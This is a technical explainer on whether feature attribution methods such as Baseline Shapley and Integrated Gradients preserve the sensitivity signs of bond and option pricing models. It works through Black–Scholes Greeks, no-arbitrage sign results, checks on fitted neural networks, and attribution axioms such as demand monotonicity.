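# Do feature attributions preserve the sensitivity signs of a pricing model?

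## Pricing models, their sensitivities and feature attribution

A pricing model is a function that takes market data, such as a stock price or an interest rate, and returns the price of a financial asset. Finance theory often determines the direction in which that price responds to an input. For example, the right to buy a stock at a set price gains value as the stock rises, and gains it faster when the stock price is already higher. Feature attribution methods, which come from machine learning, explain a model's output by dividing it among the inputs, called features. These methods are relevant to pricing because neural networks and other trained models now replace some classical formulas, and people can't read a neural network as they would a formula. In *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, Chen and Gao (2024) asked whether the resulting attributions preserve the directions given by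 theory.

### A bond and two options

A zero-coupon bond pays a single amount, the principal c, after T years and nothing before that. Its price today is the principal discounted at the interest rate r. With a constant rate and continuous compounding,

B = c·exp(−rT)

A bond that pays c = 100 in T = 10 years costs 74.08 when the rate r is 3% and 67.03 when it is 4%. The price's first derivative with respect to the rate, −T·c·exp(−rT), is negative, so the price falls as the rate rises. The second derivative, T²·c·exp(−rT), is positive, so each further rise of the same size lowers the price by less than the one before.

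Bond traders know these two quantities in a rescaled form. Duration is minus the first derivative divided by the price, which for this bond is T, or ten years. Convexity is the second derivative divided by the price, here T², or 100. At 3%, the first derivative alone gives an estimated loss of 7.41 for a one-point rise in the rate. The second-order term, ½ × 7,408 × 0.01², reduces that estimate by 0.37 to 7.04, against a true loss of 7.05. Investors usually like convexity because it reduces the loss when rates jump.

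A European call gives its holder the right to buy a stock at a fixed strike price K on a fixed maturity date. If the stock price at maturity is S_T, the call pays S_T − K when that is positive and zero otherwise. A European put gives the matching right to sell, and pays K − S_T when that is positive and zero otherwise. These payoffs are easy to write down, but it is harder to work out what an option is worth today, because S_T is not yet known.

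Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton answered that in 1973 under a set of simplifying assumptions, among them a constant interest rate and a constant volatility (the annualised standard deviation of the stock's returns). Their formula needs five inputs: today's stock price S, the strike K, the time to maturity T, the volatility σ and the risk-free interest rate r. For a stock that pays no dividend, the call and the put cost

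C = S·N(d₁) − K·exp(−rT)·N(d₂)

P = K·exp(−rT)·N(−d₂) − S·N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With S = K = 100, one year to run, 20% volatility and a 5% rate, the call costs 10.45 and the put 5.57. For testing purposes the derivation matters less than what the formula supplies: an exact price, and exact derivatives, for any combination of the five inputs. That makes it a convenient answer key. Real option prices do not follow it exactly, which is part of the appeal of models that learn from market data.

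### The Greeks, and what traders do with them

Practitioners call the partial derivatives of an option's price its Greeks. Delta and Gamma are the first and second derivatives with respect to the stock price, and Vega is the first derivative with respect to the volatility. Differentiating the formula gives the entries below, where φ is the standard normal density and the numbers are for the one-year options just described.

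| Greek | Formula | Call | Put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | N(d₁) for the call, N(d₁) − 1 for the put | 0.637 | −0.363 |
| Gamma | φ(d₁) / (Sσ√T) | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |
| Vega | S·φ(d₁)·√T | 37.5 | 37.5 |

A one-dollar rise in the stock adds about 64 cents to the call and takes about 36 cents off the put. It also raises both Deltas by Gamma, 0.019, taking the call's to about 0.656 and the put's from −0.363 to about −0.344. The put still loses value as the stock rises further, but more slowly. One extra percentage point of volatility adds about 38 cents to either contract, since larger swings raise the possible payoff and the holder owes nothing if the stock moves the wrong way.

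A trader who has sold calls on 1,000 shares can buy 637 shares and be roughly indifferent to the next small move in the stock. Gamma measures how quickly that hedge becomes inaccurate as the stock price moves. The Greeks of positions on the same stock add up, so a desk can summarise a large book in a few numbers, and institutions set limits on those numbers. According to O'Reilly's *How Traders Manage Their Risks*, a chapter of a risk-management textbook, traders calculate their Greeks at the end of each day, must act if they have exceeded an internal limit, and are likely to lose their jobs if they don't. An error in the size of a Delta leaves some exposure uncovered, while an error in its sign makes the hedge add to the exposure it should cancel.

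Banks therefore have a practical interest in explanations that get directions right. Chen and Gao cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, whose portfolio was extremely sensitive to interest rates while rates kept rising. Nobody blames attribution methods for that failure, but an explanation that understated the effect of a rate rise would hide the same kind of exposure. Regulation is a weaker motive than the research papers suggest. To support the claim that banks must explain machine-learning models clearly, Chen and Gao cite a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of April 17, rescinded that handbook, and on the same day the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, its guidance from 2011. The new joint text, the Federal Reserve's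 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones, and it mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to assess a model's conceptual soundness. It sets no enforceable standard and does not require banks to run a sign test on their attributions. The agencies will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI.

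### Dividing a price change among its inputs

Trading desks were dividing price changes among inputs long before machine learning. To explain a day's profit or loss, a desk can multiply each Greek by the day's move in the corresponding input, or reprice the position with one input changed at a time. Both methods usually leave some of the change unexplained, because the inputs moved together and the price is not linear in them. The attribution methods considered here divide the whole change among the inputs.

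*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes the attribution problem as distributing a model's output for one specific input, the explicand x, among the features. Most methods also need a baseline input x', and divide the difference f(x) − f(x'). In pricing, x might be today's market and x' the market a month ago. The method returns one number per feature, in the same currency as the price.

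Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state exactly some properties that attributions should have. Completeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi call efficiency, means that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x'). Attributions can therefore be read as amounts of money, so +3 for volatility means that volatility contributed a three-dollar increase. Linearity means that the attributions of a weighted sum of models, αf + βg, are the same weighted sum of the attributions of f and g. For a portfolio of two calls and one bond, a risk manager can then attribute each contract separately and add up the results. The dummy property means that a feature that never affects the model's output gets zero attribution, as the stock market should when a bond price does not depend on it.

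Two methods with all of these properties carry most of the discussion. Baseline Shapley adapts a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which shares out a joint cost among the players who caused it. Start with every feature at its baseline value. Switch the features to their explicand values one at a time, in some order, and credit each feature with the price change that occurs at its own switch. Then average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the model's price when the features in the set S have their explicand values and the others their baseline values, and n is the number of features, this comes to

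BShapᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that does not contain feature i. The five inputs of an option allow 120 orders but only 32 distinct combinations of values, so an exact calculation is cheap. In each order the successive changes add up to the full difference, and completeness follows.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the other method, Integrated Gradients. Here all features move at once, along the straight line from baseline to explicand, and each feature collects its own partial derivative along the way:

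IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x' + t(x − x') ) dt

The attribution is the feature's average derivative on that line, multiplied by how far the feature moved. Completeness follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the line. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the model. The method needs derivatives, so it doesn't work for models such as tree ensembles, whose output changes in steps.

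### Both methods by hand

The bond price is a function of two features, the rate r and the principal c, with T fixed at ten years. The baseline is r = 0 and c = 0, and the explicand is r = 5% and c = 100. A bond with no principal is an unusual baseline in finance, but it keeps the arithmetic short, and Chen and Gao also use it. The price rises from 0 at the baseline to 100·exp(−0.5) = 60.65 at the explicand.

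Baseline Shapley averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can switch from zero to their actual values. If the rate switches first, the price stays at zero because the principal is still zero, so the rate contributes 0 and the principal then contributes 60.65. If the principal switches first, the price rises to 100 at a zero rate, so the principal contributes 100 and the rate then contributes 60.65 − 100 = −39.35. The averages are −19.67 for the rate and 80.33 for the principal.

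For Integrated Gradients, the point a fraction t of the way along the line has a rate of 0.05t and a principal of 100t. The derivative there is exp(−0.5t) in the principal and −1,000t·exp(−0.5t) in the rate. The integral of exp(−0.5t) from 0 to 1 is 0.7869, so the principal gets 100 × 0.7869 = 78.69. The integral of t·exp(−0.5t) is 0.3608, so the rate gets 0.05 × (−1,000) × 0.3608 = −18.04. For a general rate and maturity, with u = rT, the rate's attribution is c·[exp(−u) − (1 − exp(−u))/u], as Chen and Gao report.

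| | Interest rate | Principal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | −19.67 | 80.33 | 60.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | −18.04 | 78.69 | 60.65 |
| Derivative at the explicand × move | −30.33 | 60.65 | 30.33 |

The last row is the desk's method of multiplying each sensitivity by the move, and it misses half of the price change. The other two rows agree on the signs and nearly agree on the amounts, but the two methods can differ more than this. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to explicand, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients attributes the entire increase of 1 to it. Under the Shapley calculation, the function stays at 0 until both features have switched to their explicand values, so each gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede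 that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

### Why the signs can come apart

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in one input at a single point, with every other input held fixed. An attribution is an input's share of a finite change in the model's output, usually one in which every input has moved, so the two need not agree in general.

At expiry, a put with a strike of 100 is worth 20 at the baseline stock price of 80 and 0 at the explicand price of 130. Its Delta at 130 is zero because the put is worthless there and at every nearby price. The stock price's attribution is −20 because it is the only feature that changed, and completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in the put's value. Both numbers are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar function, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, to argue against using the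 plain gradient as an attribution.

With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x'). A plot of the attribution against x is therefore the price curve shifted up or down by a constant, with the same slope and curvature at every point. With a second feature, the attribution's slope and curvature can differ from the price's when part of the price change comes from the two features moving together, because the method has to split that part between them.

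Completeness, linearity and the dummy property do not guarantee that attributions have the right signs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that one can replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with another path from baseline to explicand and keep all three properties. For example, suppose a shareholding is worth q times p, where q is the number of shares and p is the share price, and the path from (q, p) = (0, 0) to (1, 1) has three steps. First, q rises from 0 to 2 while the price is 0, which adds no value. Then p rises from 0 to 1 with two shares held, which attributes +2 to the price. Finally, q falls from 2 to 1 at a price of 1, which attributes −1 to the number of shares. The attributions sum to 1, the total change in value, but −1 has the wrong sign, because the number of shares rose between baseline and explicand and more shares never make the holding worth less. Baseline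 Shapley and Integrated Gradients do not use paths like this one, but excluding such paths requires a further axiom.

Agreement between the signs must therefore be proved for a method or tested on a model. Suppose that the price never decreases in some feature over the range of interest. One test is whether the feature's attribution is non-negative whenever all the features are at or above their baseline values. Another uses the attribution curve, which plots the feature's attribution as its value in the explicand varies while everything else, including the baseline, stays fixed. The curve should rise with the feature, as the first derivative implies, and steepen or flatten as the second derivative implies. Chen and Gao state these properties as axioms. The expected sign of an attribution also depends on the direction of the move from the baseline. If the stock has fallen below its baseline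 value, a call with a positive Delta should show a negative attribution for the stock.

### Other meanings of "sensitivity" and "monotonicity"

In the explanation literature, these words mostly refer to other things. The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, for example, gives two axioms the name Sensitivity. Part (a) requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the explicand and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. Part (b) is the dummy property. Both parts concern only whether an attribution is zero, so a method that reversed the sign of every attribution would still satisfy them.

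In benchmarks of explanation methods, "sensitivity" tends to mean how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation methods on 32 datasets. It measures sensitivity by making 20 slightly altered copies of each input and calculating the average and largest change in the explanation. Lower values are better, so an explanation with the wrong sign can get an excellent score if it is wrong in the same way for all 20 copies.

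The "monotonicity" score comes from explanation toolkits. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) implemented it in AI Explainability 360, an open-source package from IBM. The procedure starts from a baseline vector and inserts the actual values of the features with positive relevance one by one, from least to most important, recording the classifier's probability for the chosen class at each step. The probability should rise every time, and the package's documentation, AIX360's *Metrics*, gives the output as a single true or false. The procedure uses one fixed input and one fixed set of attributions, so it doesn't test whether the stock price's attribution rises when the price goes from 100 to 101.

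## Establishing which signs the model really has

Testing an attribution method requires a sign pattern to compare the attributions with. Finance theory gives the signs for the true price, but the fitted model's signs may differ, and attributions describe only the fitted model. If a network's call price falls as the stock rises over some range, a negative attribution there describes the network correctly. A tester who compares it with the theoretical sign will blame the attribution method for a fault in the network. The tester therefore needs to establish both sign patterns before computing any attributions.

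### Signs that hold without any model

The most certain sensitivity signs are those for the strike. A call with a strike of 95 pays at least as much as one with a strike of 100, wherever the stock ends up, so it can't be worth less. If it were, a trader could buy the 95 call, sell the 100 call, keep the difference and owe nothing at maturity, as Cohen, Reisinger and Wang (2020) describe in *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices*.

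Convexity follows from a similar trade, the butterfly. Buy one call at 95 and one at 105, and sell two at 100. The payoff is zero below 95, climbs to 5 at a stock price of 100, falls back to zero at 105 and stays there. Since the position can never cost its holder anything at maturity, its price today can't be negative:

C(95) − 2·C(100) + C(105) ≥ 0

For the one-year contracts used earlier, Black–Scholes gives call prices of 13.35, 10.45 and 8.02, so the butterfly costs 0.47. Neither argument depends on how the stock moves, and *Utility Maximisation with Model-independent Constraints* (2025) lists both conditions among those that call prices must meet under any model. A put's price is the matching call's price plus K·exp(−rT) − S, which is linear in K, so the put price is also convex in the strike, but it increases with the strike.

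The results above assume a market without frictions. Cohen and colleagues point out that quoted reference prices can violate these results without offering anyone a profit after costs, for instance when dealers rarely update the prices of illiquid options. A network trained on such prices can therefore learn a wrong sign.

### Delta, Gamma and Vega beyond Black–Scholes

No such trade guarantees the signs of Delta and Gamma. Calls with many strikes trade at the same time, but the stock has only one price at a time, so nobody can buy an option at one stock price and sell it at another without waiting for the stock to move. Establishing these signs therefore requires an assumption about how the stock price moves.

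One sufficient assumption is that the distribution of the stock's returns does not depend on its price level. Doubling both S and K then doubles the option price, which gives C = S·∂C/∂S + K·∂C/∂K. Solving for Delta gives (C − K·∂C/∂K)/S, which can't be negative because the call decreases in the strike. Differentiating once more gives

S²·∂²C/∂S² = K²·∂²C/∂K²

so Gamma has the same sign as the convexity in the strike. Black–Scholes satisfies the assumption.

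Bergman, Grundy and Wiener (1996), in *General Properties of Option Prices*, showed that the signs also hold when volatility depends only on the stock price and time, and the price moves without jumps. Two copies of the stock that start at different prices and receive the same random shocks can't cross, because if they ever met, they would be in the same state and would move together from then on. The copy that starts higher therefore ends at least as high, and a call on it pays at least as much. A related argument shows that the call's price is convex in the stock price. The paper extends the result to some models in which volatility follows its own random process. That process must not depend on the stock price and, for Gamma, its covariance with the stock's returns must not depend on the stock price either. The widely used Heston model meets both conditions.

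The signs can fail when the stock price can jump. In one of Bergman and colleagues' counterexamples, the stock can jump upwards only while it is below a certain level, and above that level it grows at the interest rate. If that level is 100, the interest rate is zero, the strike is 120 and the jump is 50%, a stock at 110 stays at 110, so the call is worthless. A stock at 90 may jump to 135, so the call is worth more at 90 than at 110. The example is contrived, but it shows that a positive Delta does not hold as generally as the signs in the strike.

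Vega is tied to Gamma. *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives* (2026) gives the relation for every European option under Black–Scholes, which at the start of the contract is

Vega = T·σ·S²·Gamma

For the one-year call this is 1 × 0.2 × 10,000 × 0.01876 = 37.5, as before. *Optimal hedging under fast-varying stochastic volatility* (2018) proves that Vega is positive for any convex payoff that is not a straight line. Outside Black–Scholes, Bergman and colleagues prove that raising the volatility at every time and stock price never lowers the price of a convex payoff, again for a stock without jumps whose volatility depends only on those two variables. A network's volatility input may instead be a market-wide index, such as the VIX in Chen and Gao's network. It is then reasonable to expect a positive Vega, but these theorems don't cover that case.

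| Derivative of the price | Call | Put | Basis, for a stock without dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the strike | − | + | No arbitrage |
| Second, in the strike | + | + | No arbitrage |
| Delta | + | − | Black–Scholes; volatility that depends only on time and stock price; some stochastic volatility |
| Gamma | + | + | As for Delta, with a stricter condition under stochastic volatility |
| Vega | + | + | Black–Scholes |
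| First, in the interest rate | + | − | Black–Scholes |
| First, in time to maturity | + | changes sign | No arbitrage and a non-negative rate (call) |
| Vomma (second, in volatility) | changes sign | changes sign | Black–Scholes |
| Vanna (in stock price and volatility) | changes sign | changes sign | Black–Scholes |

A plus sign means zero or positive, and a minus sign means zero or negative. Including zero matters for options far from the money, where Gamma and Vega are too small to distinguish from zero.

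### Signs that hold in only part of the range

A tester is most likely to go wrong in the last three rows. Chen and Gao's appendix lists Vomma as positive for both calls and puts, which can't be right over the whole range of volatility. A call's price rises with volatility but never exceeds the stock price, so the increase must eventually flatten, and Vomma is negative where it does.

The exact formula, which *Estimating the Hurst parameter from the zero vanna implied volatility* (2025) calls classical, is

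Vomma = Vega·d₁·d₂/σ

Vega is positive, so Vomma is negative whenever d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs. Since d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, this happens when ln(S/K) + rT lies between −σ²T/2 and +σ²T/2, a band around the money. With a strike of 100, one year to run, a 5% rate and 20% volatility, the band covers stock prices from 93.2 to 97.0. Vomma is −1.9 at a stock price of 95 and +9.9 at 100. At 80% volatility, the band widens to cover prices from 69 to 131.

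Vomma also changes sign when volatility varies and the stock price stays at 100. The option price is convex in volatility up to √(2 × 0.05) = 31.6% and concave above it. A tester who took "positive" from the appendix would wrongly reject a method that reproduces the concave part correctly. The error doesn't affect Chen and Gao's results, because their theorems don't use the sign of Vomma and their reported sweeps vary the stock price.

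Vanna measures how Delta changes with volatility. *Vanna-Volga Method for Normal Volatilities* (2018) gives a formula for options on a forward price, and the corresponding formula for options on a stock is −Vega·d₂/(S·σ√T). Vanna changes sign where d₂ = 0, which in the same example is at a stock price of 97.0. It is +0.21 at a stock price of 95 and −0.28 at 100.

The put's time to maturity is a more familiar case. A longer life gives the stock more time to move, but it also delays the payment of the strike. With the stock at 60 and a strike of 100, the put is worth 40 at expiry and only 35.2 with a year to go.

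The choice of feature can change a sign. Many networks take log-moneyness, m = ln(S/K), as their input instead of S. The put just described is convex in S, but its second derivative in m is S²·Gamma + S·Delta = 10.5 − 59.2, or about −49. The sign pattern for an attribution to log-moneyness therefore has to be worked out in m. Ordinary rescaling of an input, such as mapping it to the interval from 0 to 1, does not change the signs.

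### Checking the fitted network

A network can match prices closely and still have the wrong sensitivity signs. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(πS) to the Black–Scholes call price changes no price by more than a cent. Delta changes by up to 0.03 and stays positive near the money. But Gamma changes by up to 0.099, five times its true value of 0.019, so it turns negative at about half of the spot prices in that region.

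Ordinary training does nothing specific to prevent this. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) notes that a standard network fitted to squared price errors does not automatically satisfy the no-arbitrage conditions, and Cohen and colleagues say the same of networks trained on arbitrage-free prices. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) checked an unconstrained network for S&P 500 options in roughly 123,600 cases. The predictions were monotone in the strike in 93.5% of cases, convex in the strike in 95.1%, and monotone in time to maturity in 82.9%. The violations were mostly small and tended to arise away from the original inputs. They can still affect attributions, because an attribution method also evaluates the model away from the explicand.

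First derivatives are easy to check because automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the network's layers, gives the exact derivative of the fitted function. The tester computes it over the range of interest and counts the wrong signs. For a network that takes m as its input, Delta is (∂V/∂m)/S, where V is the network's price.

Automatic differentiation can give misleading second derivatives. Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which is linear on either side of a kink at zero. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear. Its slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. *Towards Sobolev Pruning* (2023) discusses the same problem for the payoff of a call. All of the network's curvature is at the kinks, where automatic differentiation does not register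 it.

So a check that Gamma is at least zero passes every such network, even the concave −max(0, S − 100), and a check that Gamma is strictly positive fails every such network, including good ones. Chen and Gao's option network uses ReLU, but their definitions of increasing and diminishing marginal effects use second derivatives, and a second derivative of zero satisfies the second-order part of both. They state their theory for smooth (analytic) functions, on the grounds that these can approximate non-smooth functions to any precision. That isn't enough by itself, because two functions can be close in price without being close in curvature, as the ripple shows.

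Second differences avoid the problem. A function is convex in S if

f(S + h) − 2·f(S) + f(S − h) ≥ 0

for every S and every step h, whether or not it has kinks. The step can't be too small. Neural-network software usually works with 32-bit numbers, which near a price of 10 are about 0.000001 apart. With a step of one cent, the true second difference for the one-year call is 0.0000019, and rounding can swamp it. With a step of one dollar it is 0.019. Larger steps can jump over a small dent, so it makes sense to try several.

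Another way to check convexity is to compute Delta at increasing stock prices and see whether it ever falls, which requires only first derivatives. One clear fall proves that the network is not convex. Finding no fall on the grid is weaker evidence, since Delta could dip and recover between two grid points.

The alternative is a smooth activation such as Softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), which has derivatives of every order. *A differential neural network learns stochastic differential equations and the Black-Scholes equation* (2020) compared seven activations and found that Softplus performed well, while ReLU and two of its relatives, ELU and SELU, gave less accurate estimates of Gamma. ELU looks smooth, but its second derivative jumps at zero, as *Deep learning calibration of option pricing models* (2019) points out.

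Smoothness causes a problem near expiry because an option's payoff has a kink at the strike. *Constrained deep learning for pricing and hedging european options in incomplete markets* (2025) describes the conflict between that kink and an infinitely differentiable network. One compromise, used in *A deep learning approach for pricing convertible bonds* (2026), is to keep a ReLU network for pricing, fit a Softplus network to its output, and take Delta and Gamma from the Softplus network. Anyone who tests attributions against these Greeks should compute the attributions on the Softplus network too, since the Greeks describe that network and not the ReLU one.

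### Networks built to have the right signs

Some developers build the signs into the architecture. If every weight on the paths from an input to the output is non-negative, and every activation is non-decreasing, the output can't fall when that input rises. Convexity needs activations that are both convex and non-decreasing, such as ReLU and Softplus but not tanh, which isn't convex. It also needs non-negative weights after the first layer. The first layer's weights can have any sign, because a convex function of a linear function is still convex. For a call, feeding −K into such a network through non-negative weights makes the price decreasing and convex in the strike K.

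Such a guarantee holds for every input and any weights training might produce, up to rounding. It covers only the inputs the designer constrained, which in option pricing are usually the strike and the maturity. *A Risk-Neutral Neural Operator for Arbitrage-Free SPX-VIX Term Structures* (2025), for example, describes a network whose call prices are convex in the strike and increasing in maturity. Neither property fixes the sign of Delta or Gamma. A designer can fix both signs by writing the price as S·g(K/S), with g non-negative, decreasing and convex, because the relation given earlier between the two second derivatives then holds by construction.

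Without such constraints, even sophisticated designs do not guarantee the right signs. *AFNO* (2026) studies neural operators, which are networks that return a whole price surface instead of a single price. It proves that standard designs produce surfaces that are not convex in the strike for some values of their weights. A particular trained operator may still have the right signs, but someone has to check it.

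The other approach is to penalise wrong signs during training. *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance* (2026) gives a typical penalty, the average over sampled strikes and maturities of

max(0, ∂C/∂K)² + max(0, −∂²C/∂K²)²

The training penalty is zero where the signs are right and grows with the size of the violation. It works with any differentiable architecture, and *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) explains that training is generally the only place to impose constraints more complicated than monotonicity or convexity. But the penalty doesn't rule out violations, because it acts only at the sampled points and competes with the fit to the prices. In a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so penalizing its sign has no effect on training, however concave the price is. Training on known derivatives as well as prices doesn't guarantee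 the signs either, as *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance* also makes clear.

Cohen and colleagues remove every arbitrage from a finite list of option prices by making small changes to the prices, and they suggest applying this method to the output of neural networks. The method does not change the network itself, so an attribution computed on the network still reflects the uncorrected signs.

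### The Greeks of a recent hedging network

Bhambu, Baliarsingh and colleagues (2026) give the most recent detailed look at network Greeks in *HARP-Net*. Their network adds learned corrections of limited size to the Black–Scholes price. They trained it and the comparison networks to minimise the squared profit or loss left at expiry after hedging with each network's own Delta. The data are options on the Dow Jones Industrial Average (DJX) and the S&P 100 (XEO). The table gives the average squared hedging error on test contracts (lower is better). The GRU is a recurrent network and the MLP is a plain feedforward one.

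| Model | DJX calls | DJX puts | XEO calls | XEO puts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black–Scholes | 9.50 | 9.38 | 1,046 | 1,194 |
| GRU | 55.49 | 42.29 | 1,408 | 1,491 |
| MLP | 80.77 | 102.77 | 2,690 | 3,512 |
| HARP-Net | 8.06 | 9.18 | 828 | 1,071 |

The networks without a built-in formula hedged much worse than Black–Scholes, although they were trained directly on hedging. HARP-Net hedged better than Black–Scholes, but Bhambu and colleagues could not statistically rule out equal hedging performance on any of the four datasets.

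They also examined the Greeks themselves, mostly in charts. HARP-Net's Delta correlated strongly with the Black–Scholes Delta, and its Gamma and Vega were close in size to those of the classical models. The other networks varied more, especially in Vega. They measured how much of the change in an option's value remained unexplained after accounting for selected Greeks. HARP-Net had the smallest Gamma residual on three of the four datasets and the smallest Vega residual on two. On both XEO datasets, the GRU had lower Vega residuals than HARP-Net, despite larger hedging errors.

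None of this establishes that the Greeks have the right signs. The Gamma chart shows mean absolute values, so a Gamma of −0.02 counts the same as one of +0.02. The network contains the Black–Scholes formula, so its agreement with Black–Scholes is unsurprising, and Bhambu and colleagues caution that this agreement doesn't establish that the Greeks are accurate. Their limit on the corrections applies to the price and doesn't directly constrain its derivatives, so the kind of ripple described above could still occur. The upper and lower price bounds they impose on all the networks don't enforce monotonicity or convexity either. Before using HARP-Net to test an attribution method, one would have to count how often its Delta, Gamma and Vega have the wrong sign over the range of the test.

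## Stating the sign pattern as axioms for the attribution

Once a tester knows that a network's Gamma is positive, it still isn't obvious what the stock price's attribution should look like. Chen and Gao answer with axioms that share one form: if the model has a certain sign pattern, the attribution must satisfy a certain inequality. The sign pattern has to hold at every combination of inputs between the baseline and the explicand, because an attribution method may evaluate the model anywhere in that range. If it fails there, the axiom requires nothing, and a strange attribution is no evidence against the method. (They also have axioms that compare two assets or restrict where a method may evaluate the model, but those don't concern the signs of a single price.)

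Below, Aᵢ(x) is the attribution of feature i at the explicand x, with the baseline x' and the model f held fixed.

### The sign of a single attribution

Average individual monotonicity is the most basic condition. If f never decreases in feature i, and every feature of the explicand is at or above its baseline value, then

Aᵢ(x) ≥ 0

If the price never decreases in a feature, and the feature has gone up, its attribution must not be negative. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) introduced this axiom for credit scoring, where one more missed payment should never make a borrower look safer. *Explaining Risks* (2025) writes the premise as ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0, which is equivalent for a differentiable model. If the price never increases in the feature, the attribution must not be positive. The ten-year bond's price never increases in the rate, and the rate's attributions of −19.67 and −18.04 both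 satisfy the axiom.

This kind of axiom also rules out the roundabout path in the shareholding example, where the number of shares rose to two and then fell back to one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a similar axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if no feature lowers the output on its way from baseline to explicand. For smooth (analytic) models, they state that the only attribution methods satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy property are averages over monotone paths, along which each feature moves in only one direction.

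Non-decreasing positivity assumes that the model never decreases in any feature, but for a method with linearity and the dummy property, it is enough that the model never decreases in the feature being attributed. The result therefore covers the volatility attribution for a put, whose price rises with volatility but falls with the stock price. Suppose f never decreases in feature i but falls in some others. Add a linear function of the other features, steep enough that the sum never decreases in any feature. Non-decreasing positivity then makes feature i's attribution Aᵢ non-negative for the sum. The added function doesn't involve feature i, so by the dummy property it contributes nothing to Aᵢ, and by linearity Aᵢ is also non-negative for f alone.

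### Demand monotonicity

The next condition compares two explicands that differ only in feature i. If f never decreases in feature i, then for every c > 0

Aᵢ(x with xᵢ raised by c) ≥ Aᵢ(x)

In other words, the attribution curve never falls. The signs are reversed for the bond, so each rise in the rate should make the rate's attribution more negative. Under baseline Shapley, that attribution goes from −19.67 at a rate of 5% to −31.61 at 10%.

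The name "demand monotonicity" comes from the economics of cost sharing, where a rule divides the joint cost of a service among users who each demand some amount of it. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, made demand monotonicity one of four axioms for such rules. Under a rule that violates it, a user can lower their own bill by demanding more. They showed that, among rules that are additive in the cost function and have the dummy property, the random-order rules are exactly the ones that satisfy demand monotonicity and independence from units of measurement. Random-order rules work like baseline Shapley, except that they may give some orders more weight than others. The paper also shows that demand monotonicity conflicts with an axiom behind Aumann–Shapley pricing, the cost-sharing ancestor of Integrated Gradients.

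*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proved a similar result for attribution. For functions that are linear in each feature separately, such as shares times price, only random-order methods satisfy additivity, a dummy axiom and a non-negativity axiom. The weights these methods put on the orders may vary with the feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi later listed demand monotonicity among the desirable properties of machine-learning attributions. They treated demands as feature values, the cost function as the model, and zero demand as the baseline. Cost sharing assumes that demands are non-negative and that joint cost never falls when demand rises, but neither restriction carries over to prices.

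Chen doubts that demand monotonicity is always necessary. One argument compares the attributions of min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3) at (1, 1) and (2, 2). This argument fails because both features change between those points, and the axiom covers changes in only one. The better argument is that if the question is what a rise since yesterday did, yesterday's market can be the baseline, and average individual monotonicity already gives the right sign.

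That is fine for a daily profit-and-loss report, where the baseline moves forward every day. It doesn't help a risk manager who stresses the rate by one, two and three points and reports all three attributions against the same baseline. If the third attribution is smaller in size than the second, a reader could conclude that the last point of the rate rise increased the bond's value.

### When demand monotonicity implies the right sign

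Chen calls demand monotonicity the stronger condition and gives a one-line proof that takes the lower of the two explicands as the baseline. But the axiom only compares explicands that differ in one feature, and the baseline usually differs from the explicand in several.

The proof needs an extra assumption, that a feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution whatever the values of the other features. Suppose f never decreases in feature i and xᵢ ≥ x'ᵢ. Let z be the explicand x with only feature i reset to its baseline value. The assumption gives Aᵢ(z) = 0. Raising feature i from x'ᵢ to xᵢ turns z into x, so demand monotonicity gives Aᵢ(x) ≥ Aᵢ(z) = 0.

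The claim is false without the assumption, as the shareholding example shows. Suppose a method always takes the roundabout path through two shares, whatever the final number of shares q and the final price p. It attributes 2p to the share price and (q − 2)·p to the number of shares. Each attribution rises with its own feature, and the two add up to q·p. The same three-step method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and demand monotonicity for any model with two features, yet it gave the number of shares an attribution of −1.

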